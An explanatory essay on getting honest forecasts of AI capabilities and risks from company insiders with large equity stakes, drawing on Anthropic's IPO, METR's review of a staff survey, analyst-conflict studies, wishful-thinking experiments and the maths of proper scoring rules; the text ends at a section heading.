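# Eliciting honest AI capability and risk forecasts from experts with financial stakes

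## Who is asked, and what could make the answer dishonest?

Governments, companies and researchers who have to plan for uncertain events often ask specialists how likely those events are, a practice statisticians call expert elicitation. The result is usually a probability forecast, which is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that a defined event will happen by a defined date. The practice is awkward for artificial intelligence because the people who know most about the next systems work for the companies building them, and many own shares in those companies. Economists, statisticians and forecasting researchers have proposed various ways to get truthful forecasts from these experts, including paying for accuracy, setting up betting markets and changing what the experts own.

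Suppose a regulator asks an engineer at a leading AI developer for the chance that, within two years, a model will do most of the research that goes into building new AI models. The engineer has worked with systems the public has not seen, so she is an insider, someone with non-public knowledge of a developer's systems or plans. Her belief is that the chance is 40%. Her report is the number she gives the regulator, which may differ from her belief. The regulator will use the answer in deciding whether developers need a licence before large training runs, and the engineer owns shares in her employer.

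The hypothetical case is close to a real one. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a 60% or higher chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028.

### How much money is at stake

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, found in the registration papers that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion units of other equity. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, valued these holdings at about $232 billion at the offer price, or roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees.

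Most of them have less than that. Fore cites an estimate that at least 400 early hires hold $100 million or more. Cameron cites another estimate of 600, with up to 2,800 people holding more than $10 million, which would leave nearly half the staff below $10 million. Both are rough estimates by outsiders.

Staff also cannot sell all their stock quickly. According to Fore, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Until they sell, each 1% move in the share price changes the value of the average holding by about $440,000, far more than a public body is likely to pay for a forecast. The seven co-founders, with about $19.9 billion each, have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge changes who will spend the money, but a founder who wants to fund a cause still has a reason to want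 a high share price.

Anthropic's governance makes some allowance for the conflict of interest. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust of "financially disinterested trustees" with the power to elect most of the board. The trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, which is not the same as training models day to day. A regulator who wants first-hand knowledge of that work will mostly have to get it from shareholders.

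### What the engineer stands to gain or lose

The engineer has a stake in the outcome if her wealth or welfare depends on whether the forecast event happens, whatever she reports. For someone at Anthropic, the link is fairly direct. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets automating AI research as the company's core business plan and notes that the company expects to lose to rivals without it. Its staff would probably be richer if the regulator's event happened.

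But the value of her shares depends on the event, not on what she writes on the form, so this stake does not by itself give her a reason to lie. It can still bias her beliefs. And if the regulator starts paying for accuracy, she may hedge by shading her report so that the payment is larger if her shares do badly.

A stake in the decision is a gain or loss that depends on what other people do after reading the forecast. If an answer of 40% would lead the regulator to require a licence that delays the company's next model, and 10% would not, the engineer makes money by writing 10%. This matters much more if the engineer is the only insider on the panel than if she is one of two hundred, because a single answer then has more influence on the regulator.

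An expert also faces pressures unrelated to what she owns. Her manager may see her answer, and her next job is likely to be at one of a handful of similar firms. Her contract probably forbids her to discuss unreleased results, and if the company is publicly traded, discussing them carelessly can also raise problems under securities law. Some employers have gone further. OpenAI, for example, tied departing staff's equity to promises not to criticise the company. Even if she gives only a number, she can reveal something about unreleased work. If her answer jumps from 20% to 70% in the week an internal training run finishes, the regulator can infer something about the run.

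### Which way the pressure pushes

Insiders don't always shade their answers in the same direction, so a reader can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a few points. An investor who hears "40%" may expect growth and buy, while a regulator who hears the same number may impose rules. The engineer's shares therefore give her a reason to overstate the probability to investors and understate it to regulators. But she may still write 70% for a regulator if the technology frightens her and she wants the licence, even if it could make her shares less valuable. She may also write 70% to benefit her shares, if she thinks a licence would hurt smaller rivals more than her employer.

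Anthropic's public statements in 2026 show how hard it is for outsiders to tell which way a company's financial stake biases its claims. In June the company published an essay, *When AI builds itself*, which combined large claims about what its models could do with a warning that people might lose control of systems that can build their own successors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, pointed out that the essay appeared about a week after the company had filed confidential papers for its share offering, and that some observers suspected hype. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused the company of using talk of safety to slow its rivals through regulation, which the company denies. Readers could therefore take the essay as salesmanship, lobbying or candour, and they can't tell which it is from the text alone.

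Readers of the share prospectus disagreed too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, was struck that a company selling stock would warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought the same filing played the danger down "quite a lot". Both can be right, since Nolan compared it with ordinary prospectuses and Mowshowitz judged it against a much graver view of the danger. Companies also list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so such a warning is weak evidence of what anyone believes.

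In a third example, the public claim leaned towards understatement. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, had access to the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public wording may have been innocent, because Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Still, a regulator who assumed that AI companies always exaggerate would have corrected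 this figure in the wrong direction.

### Lying, silence and wishful belief

Suppose the engineer gives the regulator an answer of 10%. The simplest explanation is that she is deliberately misreporting, and believes 40% but wrote 10% because it suits her. The remedy is to reward the honest answer more than the lie, or to remove whatever she would gain by lying.

An insider might also not reply. A payment formula can't score a missing answer, and the insiders who reply may hold different views from those who don't. Anonymity, legal protection or the employer's permission to speak makes insiders more likely to reply.

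Motivated belief is harder to deal with. After years among colleagues whose wealth and standing depend on a particular view, the engineer may have come to sincerely believe the 10% figure. A reward for honesty would then still produce an answer of 10%. Motivated belief can also push forecasts up, since people who have staked their careers on a technology may like to think its breakthrough is near. The regulator has to either detect the bias, by comparing her with her own past record or with forecasters who have no stake, or prevent it by reducing the stake before the belief forms.

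These failures are difficult to tell apart in practice, as an Anthropic survey from early 2026 shows. The survey was meant to assess whether the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher. The model had outgrown most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five people at first gave answers that implied a higher risk than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

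METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with Anthropic's staff survey. Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers pointed to more risk, and staff may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. One of the five never directly answered the question, so the company counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic opened the survey by telling staff that it was a main input on "ruling out" a level of capability that the company's safety policy treats as more dangerous, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

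METR saw no sign that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had received only summaries of them. The record looks the same whether an employee corrected a misunderstanding or gave in to the boss. METR also agreed that the risk from this model was very low, based largely on its own tests and months of public use.

### What makes a forecast good, and what makes it honest

METR also doubted that the staff were calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they stated matched how often the events happened. Suppose the engineer has answered "20%" to fifty past questions. If about ten of those events happened, she is calibrated at that level. If twenty-five did, her "20%" has meant something like 50%. A calibrated forecast can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide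 which days to carry an umbrella.

It also takes many answers to measure. Her single 40% forecast on research automation can't pass or fail such a test, because an event with a 40% chance could plausibly happen or not. A good record on questions that didn't affect the value of anything she owned is also limited evidence of her honesty on one that does.

The survey form would not have shown the difference anyway, because its lowest option was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who saw a 1% chance and someone who saw a 49% chance would have ticked the same box. METR recommended adding an option for chances under 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

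Checking a forecast requires somebody to settle the question by an observed outcome, under rules fixed in advance. Forecasters call this resolution. A mechanism is the wider set of rules for whom to ask, what answers to allow, and what each person receives depending on the answers and the outcome. Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible if telling the truth is each participant's best move, given what that participant wants.

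Plausible mechanisms can easily fail this test. Say the regulator promises the engineer $1,000 if her answer is on the right side of 50%. If she believes the probability is 40%, she does equally well by writing 40%, 25% or 3%, so the payment gives her no reason to tell the truth. A proper scoring rule fixes this with a payment formula under which an expert who cares only about the expected payment does best by reporting her true belief. But someone with $44 million in shares is unlikely to care only about that payment.

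### Why AI questions are hard to settle

Many of these tools score forecasts against an outcome, but AI questions often lack a clear one, partly because their terms are vague. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can match people across most intellectual work, but there is no agreed test for it. "Most AI research" is almost as vague. METR pointed out that if AI systems ran every experiment and analysed every result while people only chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously without full automation. A question about full automation would then resolve "no" even though the situation the regulator was worried about had occurred. Thresholds can also change, and the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D".

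Even people with inside access to an AI company can't measure its progress precisely. METR studied how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's estimate was about twice as fast, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If someone had asked in advance whether the pace would double, this range would not have settled the question.

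The evidence is also largely secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. An outside judge resolving a question about the same company would have to trust either the company or a reviewer who cannot share the evidence behind its conclusions.

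The regulator's two-year horizon is short for this field, where many questions about risk reach decades ahead. By the time such a question resolves, the engineer may have sold her shares, changed careers or died, so a reward for accuracy that far off matters little to her compared with what a convenient answer earns her this year.

Forecasts of rare catastrophes are the hardest to check. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, a figure that Nolan sets beside the prospectus. Humanity's survival would refute neither end of that range, because we can observe only one outcome. Forecasts of smaller disasters are not much easier to check. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten unrelated events a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If 1% is right, there is still about a 90% chance that none of the ten happens,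 in which case both forecasters have clean records even though one understated the danger tenfold. A prize for accuracy would also favor low forecasts of extinction, because it could be paid only if humanity survived, and a low forecast would then look right.

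## Do financial stakes bend forecasts?

Most forecasts of AI risk won't resolve for years, but in finance, researchers can check many predictions against share prices and company earnings within months. Some have used those records to look for bias among forecasters with something to gain. Others have run experiments that randomly assign who profits from which outcome. Many of these studies found that forecasts were biased towards the profitable answer, though some found no bias or a bias in the opposite direction. In the studies that did find bias towards the profitable answer, paying people more for accuracy mostly didn't reduce it.

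### Stock analysts and their banks' clients

Analysts at investment banks advise investors to buy or sell shares in companies that may also be paying the bank for other work. The conflict is sharpest when a company first sells shares to the public. The company hires a lead underwriter, the bank that prices the shares and finds buyers, and that bank's analyst often helps examine the company beforehand. The analyst then knows the company better than rivals do, but also has more reason to praise it. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) reports that analysts who helped win underwriting work could earn bonuses two to four times those of analysts who didn't.

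Michaely and Womack followed 391 US companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. In the companies' first year on the market, analysts issued 214 "buy" recommendations, 112 from lead underwriters and 102 from other brokers. Over the next twelve months, the underwriters' picks returned an average of 5.3% less than shares in companies of similar size, while the other brokers' picks returned 13.1% more. Returns on new companies vary so much that the true gap between the two groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 34 percentage points. If superior knowledge had been the main influence on the underwriters' recommendations, their picks should have done better than the other brokers'.

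Of the 14 large brokers in the sample, 12 had better results when they recommended other banks' clients than when they recommended their own, which suggests that the gap wasn't simply due to worse analysts at the underwriting banks. In the 30 days before a recommendation, shares in the underwriters' own clients had fallen by an average of 1.6% relative to similar companies, while shares recommended by other brokers had risen by 4.1%.

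Investors seem to have allowed for some of this bias. Prices rose 2.7% around an underwriter's recommendation and 4.4% around another broker's, although that difference could be due to chance. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts’ Conflicts Matter?*, also found an upward bias, but concluded that investors discounted it properly, because shares did no worse over the following year when the analyst had a larger conflict. However, investors had many recommendations to learn from, while a regulator with a handful of AI forecasts has much less evidence.

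None of this proves that the analysts were lying. A bank may win a company's business because its analyst already sincerely admired the company.

### What the 2003 settlement changed

In April 2003, ten of the largest US investment banks reached a settlement with regulators over these conflicts. Under the settlement and related rules, banks had to physically separate analysts from bankers, keep bankers out of decisions about research budgets, and stop paying analysts from banking revenue. The ten banks also had to give clients reports from at least three independent research firms for five years. Regulators later relaxed some of the provisions (Wu, Wilson and Wu, 2017, *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias*).

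*Conflict-of-Interest Reforms and Investment Bank Analysts' Research Biases* (Guan, Lu and Wong, 2011) compared 1998 to 2001 with 2004 to 2007. It used analysts at independent research firms as a comparison group so that a change in market mood wouldn't look like an effect of the reforms. The ten banks' recommendations became less optimistic relative to this group, but their earnings forecasts didn't. Investment banks' earnings forecasts also became less accurate. Analysts may have lost what they used to learn from working on deals, and research departments lost the funding that came with that work.

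*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative after the reforms, and that analysts with ties to a company were no longer more likely to rate it optimistically. Those analysts still avoided pessimistic ratings, though, and recommendations overall became less informative. Many brokers also switched from five rating levels to three, which may explain part of the apparent drop in optimism.

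Still, the fall was largest where regulators had intervened most, which suggests that some of the earlier optimism was a response to pay. The loss of accuracy also matters for AI, because a regulator who excluded everyone with shares in an AI company might get forecasts that are less biased but come from people who know less.

### Experiments that hand out stakes by chance

Banks choose their clients and analysts choose their banks, so these records can't fully separate the effect of a stake from the sort of person who ends up with one. In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) assigned the stakes himself. He showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price, between £4,000 and £16,000, which their predictions could not affect. Students assigned to be "Farmers" earned more real money if the price turned out high, and "Bakers" earned more if it turned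 out low. Everyone saw the same charts and could earn a bonus for accuracy under a proper scoring rule.

Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than Bakers did (standard error £123), a gap of a little under 4% of the possible range. This excludes 13 students who admitted afterwards that they had sometimes adjusted their answers away from what they believed. Including them reduces the gap to £390, which hedging would explain, since it leads Farmers to predict lower prices and Bakers higher ones. The gap was £635 on charts that students found hard to predict and £269 on the others.

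Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022), in *Farmers and Bakers*, ran a modified version online with 181 people and got the opposite result. Their Bakers predicted prices $427 higher than their Farmers did. The researchers paid participants differently, which may matter. They offered $10 for any prediction within $50 of the right price, and they don't mention paying out the wheat profits in real money. They did find that cattle producers were optimistic when predicting bull prices, but the optimism disappeared when the producers also saw breeding data on the animals.

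*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) used threats in a larger set of five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, people saw a striped pattern flash on a screen and said whether it tilted left or right. One of the two tilts meant they might get a mild electric shock a few seconds later. Their answer had no effect on the shock, so they did best by reporting what they saw. In the next three, the threat was losing money. Across these four experiments, people correctly identified 78.1% of the harmless patterns but only 69.8% of the threatening ones.

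The fifth experiment compared losses with gains. Some people started with £16 and lost 50p whenever a certain pattern appeared. Others gained 50p whenever one appeared, and both groups had the same possible earnings. The people facing losses showed a wishful bias of about 14 percentage points. Those facing gains leaned about 5 points the other way, perhaps because some were hedging. Earlier experiments had mostly offered gains, which may be why their results were so mixed.

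It's unclear which of these groups a shareholder resembles. An engineer who already thinks of $44 million as hers may dread losing it, while a colleague with options she can't yet exercise may see them as a possible gain.

### Does paying more for accuracy help?

Some economists model wishful thinking as a trade-off between the pleasure of a belief and the consequences of being wrong. In the version that Mayraz tested, the bias is proportional to κσ²/α, where κ is how much a person gains for each pound the price rises, σ² measures how uncertain she is, and α is the size of the accuracy bonus. A bonus five times as large should therefore cut the bias to a fifth. In a rival theory, people don't weigh those consequences, so the bias is proportional to κσ² and the bonus makes no difference.

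Mayraz ran sessions with maximum bonuses of £1, £2 and £5, and the gap between Farmers and Bakers was £298, about £560 and £645 respectively. The increase could easily be chance, but the results are hard to reconcile with the gap falling to a fifth as the bonus rose from £1 to £5. Engelmann and colleagues varied the bonus much more, by factors of 20 to 200.

| Experiment | People | Smallest and largest bonus | Average bias | Did the larger bonus shrink it? |
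|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayraz, wheat prices | 132 | £1 and £5 | £452 | No |
| Engelmann and colleagues, tilted pattern, electric shock | 60 | €1 and €20 | 4.1 points | No clear change |
| Tilted pattern, loss of money | 221 | £0.10 and £8 | 16.5 points | No |
| Sequence of eight patterns, loss of money | 426 | £0.05 and £10 | 4.3 points | No |
| Counting coloured dots, loss of money | 407 | £0.05 and £10 | 8.5 points | Only among some who counted |

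With larger bonuses, people took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but trying harder didn't help them see a pattern that had already vanished. In the dot task, they had up to 40 seconds to decide whether a screen held more red or blue dots, so they could count them. The larger bonus reduced the bias among the 38% who said they sometimes counted, and the 9% who always counted showed little bias under either bonus. This evidence is weaker than the rest because people chose whether to count, and the bonus had no clear effect on the bias across the whole sample.

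Engelmann and colleagues also review earlier studies, most of which found that payment didn't help. In one, offers of up to $50 didn't correct football fans' optimism about their own team. In one exception, payment reduced self-serving memory errors.

Accuracy payments should therefore work better against lying than against motivated belief. They can change a sincere belief only by leading the engineer to look at more evidence, for example by rereading internal test results she had dismissed. Even then, the next two years would remain uncertain enough to allow a wishful answer. The regulator might do better to pay for the extra research directly.

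The experiments are a poor guide to how large the bias would be in someone with millions at stake. When Engelmann and colleagues raised the threatened loss from 10p to £5, the bias grew by less than 3 points, and that increase could be due to chance. Mayraz halved the stakes in some sessions and saw roughly half the bias, but he had too few students to be sure of the difference.

### Telling bias from better knowledge

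Suppose engineers at an AI company put the chance of automated AI research within two years at 40%, and outside forecasters put it at 15%. The engineers may be biased by their shares, or they may have seen results that outsiders haven't. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* treats the insiders' advantage as a lead in time, and notes that a two-month lead could contain far more information if progress speeds up. The gap between the two groups' forecasts could then widen even if the engineers' bias stayed the same.

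One way to separate the two is to track the same people's forecasts as their stakes change. If the engineer's forecasts fall after she sells most of her shares, while those of colleagues who kept theirs don't change, the shares are a plausible cause. But she may have sold because she had already lost confidence. A change she didn't choose, such as the company letting some staff sell for the first time, is better evidence. Leaving the company is a poor test, because she loses access to internal results at about the same time as her stake.

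The regulator can also ask the engineer about events that don't affect her wealth. Michaely and Womack made a similar comparison between each broker's record on its own clients and its record on other companies. The two sets of questions need to be similarly uncertain, because Mayraz found more bias where the evidence was less clear, as did Engelmann and colleagues. The engineer will also know most about the questions on which she has most at stake, so her errors there could be smaller but still lean more to one side. The direction of her errors is therefore better evidence of bias than their size.

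Comparing two statements by the same person can help distinguish lying from sincere optimism. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, compared the recommendations and earnings forecasts that analysts issued at the same time. An analyst who honestly overrates a company should be too optimistic in both, while one who only wants to please the bank can limit the optimism to the statement that wins business. The regulator could likewise compare the engineer's survey answer with the assumptions in her team's internal plans, if the company will share them.

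What an expert does with her own money is also evidence of whether she believes her forecast. If she tells investors that a breakthrough is almost certain while selling every share she can, her forecast deserves less trust. Someone who sincerely holds a wishful belief would be more likely to keep her shares, so this test can detect lying but not motivated belief. The test is also noisy, because a person with nearly all her wealth in one company has good reason to sell whatever she believes, and she may have scheduled her sales months earlier to avoid accusations of insider trading. A sudden departure from her usual pattern, or from that of colleagues with similar holdings, is stronger evidence than the sale itself.

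### Correcting a forecast from past errors

If a group has already answered many questions that have since resolved, the regulator can estimate its bias and remove it from a new forecast. Subtracting percentage points doesn't work well, because taking 15 points off a forecast of 10% gives a negative probability. Statisticians usually work in log-odds, defined for a probability p as

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

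The log-odds are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below.

Suppose the company's engineers had forecast a 70% chance that AI systems would reach each of 100 milestones by a given date, but only 55 were reached in time.

1. The engineers' forecast of 70% has log-odds of ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85.
2. The actual frequency of 55% has log-odds of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20.
3. The estimated bias is the difference, 0.65.
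4. A new forecast of 40% has log-odds of ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41. Subtracting the bias gives −1.05.
5. Converting back, 1/(1 + e^1.05) is about 26%.

The regulator would therefore read the engineers' 40% as about 26%. With 100 independent questions, the 95% range for the corrected figure runs from about 19% to 34%. With 20 questions and the same hit rate, it runs from about 13% to 46%, so the data couldn't rule out that the engineers had no bias. AI questions are rarely independent, since one unexpectedly good model can settle dozens of them at once, so the true range would be wider.

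The calculation corrects for the engineers' bias but doesn't show what caused it. Suppose forecasters with no stake gave 60% on the same 100 questions. That is also too high, by 0.20 in log-odds, so at most about 0.44 of the engineers' error is specific to them. The regulator should still subtract the full 0.65 from the engineers' forecast, but only the 0.44 is relevant to whether their shares caused the error. Even that could have other causes, such as a tendency for optimists to join AI companies.

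The method assumes that the same shift applies at every probability, but it may not. If events that the engineers called 10% likely happened 20% of the time, their low forecasts were too low while their high ones were too high, and a single downward shift would make the low forecasts worse. With enough resolved questions, a statistician can fit a slope as well as a shift to correct both errors.

The correction fails more seriously when the stakes differ between the old questions and the new one. The engineers may have answered the old questions in a survey read by investors, while the new one comes from a regulator whose licensing requirement they want to avoid, so their answers may now lean low. If an engineer believes 40% and writes 10%, the correction lowers her answer to about 5.5%, even further from her belief. The old questions may also have been easier. Forecasts of published benchmark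 scores leave less room for wishful thinking than forecasts about the automation of research, so a correction based on benchmarks may be too small.

Experts can also adapt to the correction. An engineer who knows that the regulator will subtract 0.65 from the log-odds of her forecast can write 56% if she wants the corrected figure to be 40%. The regulator can't easily keep the formula secret if it has to justify its decisions in public.

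### Has anyone tested AI company staff?

No known study applies these tests to AI company staff. The closest work compares staff with other groups. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts from AI company employees, academic economists, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. Differences between such groups can't by themselves show the effect of owning shares, because the groups also differ in what they know and in who chose to join them. Some evidence on technology company staff comes from Google, where employees trading in internal prediction markets leaned towards outcomes that were good for the company.

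Selection bias is a particular problem in this field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argued that people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to research it, and estimated that this made published predictions decades too early. It inferred the bias partly from disagreement between groups of researchers. But we can't tell from disagreement alone which group is wrong, and rapid progress since then makes it less safe to assume that the later dates were the unbiased ones.

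General views about AI can also tilt forecasts, even among people who own no shares in AI companies. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on specific benchmarks. A researcher could compare employees only with outsiders who hold the same general view, but that might hide part of the effect of owning shares, because ownership could have shaped the employees' view.

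An AI company could run a better test with records it already has. Two engineers who joined a year apart may do the same work and see the same results but hold very different amounts of stock because the share price rose in between. If the company asked both for forecasts and linked the answers to their holdings, it could see whether the engineer with more stock leaned further towards outcomes that would raise the share price. Early recruits may have been more optimistic to begin with, so the company would also need forecasts from before the price rose, or enough resolved questions to compare the direction of the engineers' errors.

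## Can a scoring rule get the truth from someone with a stake in the outcome?

A proper scoring rule is enough to get an honest answer from an expert who only wants the largest expected payment. But an expert whose wealth also depends on the event may do better by shifting her answer away from what she believes, even if she has no wish to mislead anyone.

Assume for now that the engineer doesn't care what the regulator decides, and that the regulator can pay her when the question resolves in two years.

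### The quadratic and logarithmic scores

Under the quadratic score, the expert receives a fixed fee and then pays b times the squared gap between her report and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose b is $1,000 and the engineer believes the chance is 40%. If she reports 40%, she loses 1,000 × 0.6² = $360 if the event happens and 1,000 × 0.4² = $160 if it doesn't, so her expected loss is 0.4 × 360 + 0.6 × 160 = $240. If she reports 10% instead, she loses $810 if the event happens and $10 if it doesn't, so her expected loss is $330, which is $90 more than if she reports honestly.

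The same holds for any belief p and report r. Her expected charge is

b[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²] = b(r − p)² + bp(1 − p).

The last term doesn't contain r, so she can't affect it. The term b(r − p)² is zero when she reports her belief and positive otherwise, so the quadratic score is proper. Misreporting costs her b(r − p)² on average. Because that cost grows with the square of the gap between her report and her belief, small lies cost her little: shading her answer by 5 points would cost her $2.50.

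The logarithmic score pays a + b ln(r) if the event happens and a + b ln(1 − r) if it doesn't, where a is a fixed fee. The expert's expected payment is highest when p/r = (1 − p)/(1 − r), which again means r = p. This score penalizes misplaced confidence much more heavily. An expert who reports 0% for an event that then happens faces an unlimited loss, so in practice a regulator would have to rule out reports very close to 0% or 100%.

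The difference matters for rare disasters. Suppose an expert believes a disaster has a 1% chance of happening but reports 0.1%. With b at $1,000, the lie costs her about 8 cents in expectation under the quadratic score and about $14 under the logarithmic one.

There are many other proper scoring rules. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, set out a known result that describes all of them for yes-or-no questions. Draw a convex curve g, meaning one that bends upwards all the way from a report of 0 to a report of 1. At the expert's report, draw the tangent, the straight line that just touches the curve there. The height of this line at 1 is her payment if the event happens, and its height at 0 is her payment if it doesn't. Her expected payment is the height of the line at her belief:

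expected payment = g(r) + (p − r)g′(r),

where g′(r) is the slope of the curve at r. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so she gets the most by making it touch at p. For the quadratic score, the curve is −br(1 − r) plus the fee. A regulator who cares most about small probabilities can pick a curve that bends sharply near zero, as the logarithmic one does.

### Why a shareholder might report 20% when she believes 50%

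Suppose the engineer will have $4 million if the event happens and $1 million if it doesn't. If she is risk-neutral, meaning that an extra dollar is worth the same to her however rich she is, her shares don't affect her report. Her expected wealth is the expected value of the shares plus the expected score, and her report changes only the score.

Most people are risk-averse, so an extra dollar matters less to them the richer they are. A payment is therefore worth more to the engineer if the event doesn't happen, because she then has only $1 million. She can't move the value of her shares from one case to the other, but she can hedge by reporting a lower probability, which shifts some of her score payment to the case where the event doesn't happen.

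To work out how far she will lower it, let u be her utility from wealth and u′ the value to her of one more dollar.

1. If she raises her report slightly, her payment rises at a rate of 2b(1 − r) if the event happens and falls at a rate of 2br if it doesn't.
2. The expected benefit is p × 2b(1 − r) × u′(wealth if the event happens). The expected cost is (1 − p) × 2br × u′(wealth if not).
3. At her best report, the benefit and the cost are equal. Cancelling 2b and rearranging gives

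r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] × [u′(wealth if the event happens) / u′(wealth if not)].

Switching to the logarithmic score wouldn't help, because the same equation holds for every proper scoring rule.

A common assumption is that utility is the logarithm of wealth, so u′ is 1/wealth. A dollar is then worth four times as much to someone with $1 million as to someone with $4 million. If the engineer believes the chance is 50% and the score is small compared with her wealth, r/(1 − r) is 1/4 and she reports 20%. If she believes it is 40%, she reports about 14%.

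If b is $1,000, an honest report of 50% costs her $250 whether or not the event happens. A report of 20% costs her $640 if it happens and $40 if it doesn't. By reporting 20% instead of 50%, she gives up $390 when she is rich to gain $210 when she is poorer, and that $210 is worth as much to her as $840 would be if she were rich.

This engineer hedges by understating the chance of a breakthrough, because the breakthrough would make her rich. People usually fear the opposite, that shareholders will hype the technology. Wishful thinking would push her forecast up, as it did for the "Farmers" in Mayraz's experiment, so the two biases could partly cancel out. An investor who had bet against AI companies would hedge by overstating the chance.

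The regulator could solve the equation for the engineer's actual belief, but only if it knew her wealth in both cases and how risk-averse she is. If it knew only her wealth, a report of 20% could come from very different beliefs, depending on her risk aversion.

| Engineer's attitude to risk | Value of a dollar at $1 million compared with $4 million | Belief behind a report of 20% |
|---|---|---|
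| Risk-neutral | The same | 20% |
| Logarithmic utility | 4 times | 50% |
| More risk-averse (u′ = 1/wealth²) | 16 times | 80% |

Raising the payment has little effect on the report. If b were $1 million and the engineer had to pay the charge out of her own wealth, she would report about 22% instead of 20%.

The engineer may not bother to hedge over small sums. With b at $1,000, reporting 20% is worth about as much to her as a sure gain of $90, which is trivial for a millionaire. But an expert with no stake would also lose only $90 from the same misreport. If the engineer ignores sums of that size, the score doesn't give her much reason to be honest either.

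### The condition that shareholders fail

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that risk aversion hardly matters if the payments are small, because a person's utility is nearly linear over a few dollars. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti’s Methods of Elicitation*, found that the rest of the expert's fortune must also be independent of the event. In the example above, a few dollars hardly change the value of a dollar to the engineer in either case, but a dollar is still worth four times as much in one case as in the other.

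Other ways of eliciting forecasts have the same problem. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) compares scoring rules with choices between lotteries and with promissory notes, which pay a fixed sum if the event happens. All three methods reveal the true belief of a risk-neutral expert. If she is risk-averse but has no stake, the lottery choices still reveal her belief, and the other two methods get closer to it as the payments shrink towards zero. If she is risk-averse and has a stake, all three methods can fail.

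This is partly because economists tend to measure beliefs through choices between bets. In lecture notes, the economist P. J. Healy defines believing that an event has probability p as being indifferent between getting a sum of money if it happens and getting the same sum with probability p. By this definition, the engineer with logarithmic utility who thinks the chance is 50% believes it is 20%. She would be indifferent between $1,000 if the event happens and a 20% chance of $1,000 from a random draw, because the bet on the event pays only when she is already rich.

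Experts have a larger stake in some questions than in others. A narrow benchmark score may barely affect the value of an AI company, while the automation of AI research could change it enormously. The regulator could therefore expect less hedging on the benchmark question, but it would learn less about what it wants to know.

A different problem arises if the engineer can also hedge by betting on the event elsewhere at fixed odds. Armantier and Treich show that, over a range of beliefs, her best report is the probability implied by those odds. Suppose the odds imply 30%. If she is reporting more than that, she can lower her report and replace the lost winnings more cheaply with an outside bet. So she reports 30% and acts on her real belief through the size of her bet, which the regulator may never see. Her report becomes informative again only when her belief is far enough from the odds that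 she bets nothing or as much as she can.

### Paying in lottery tickets

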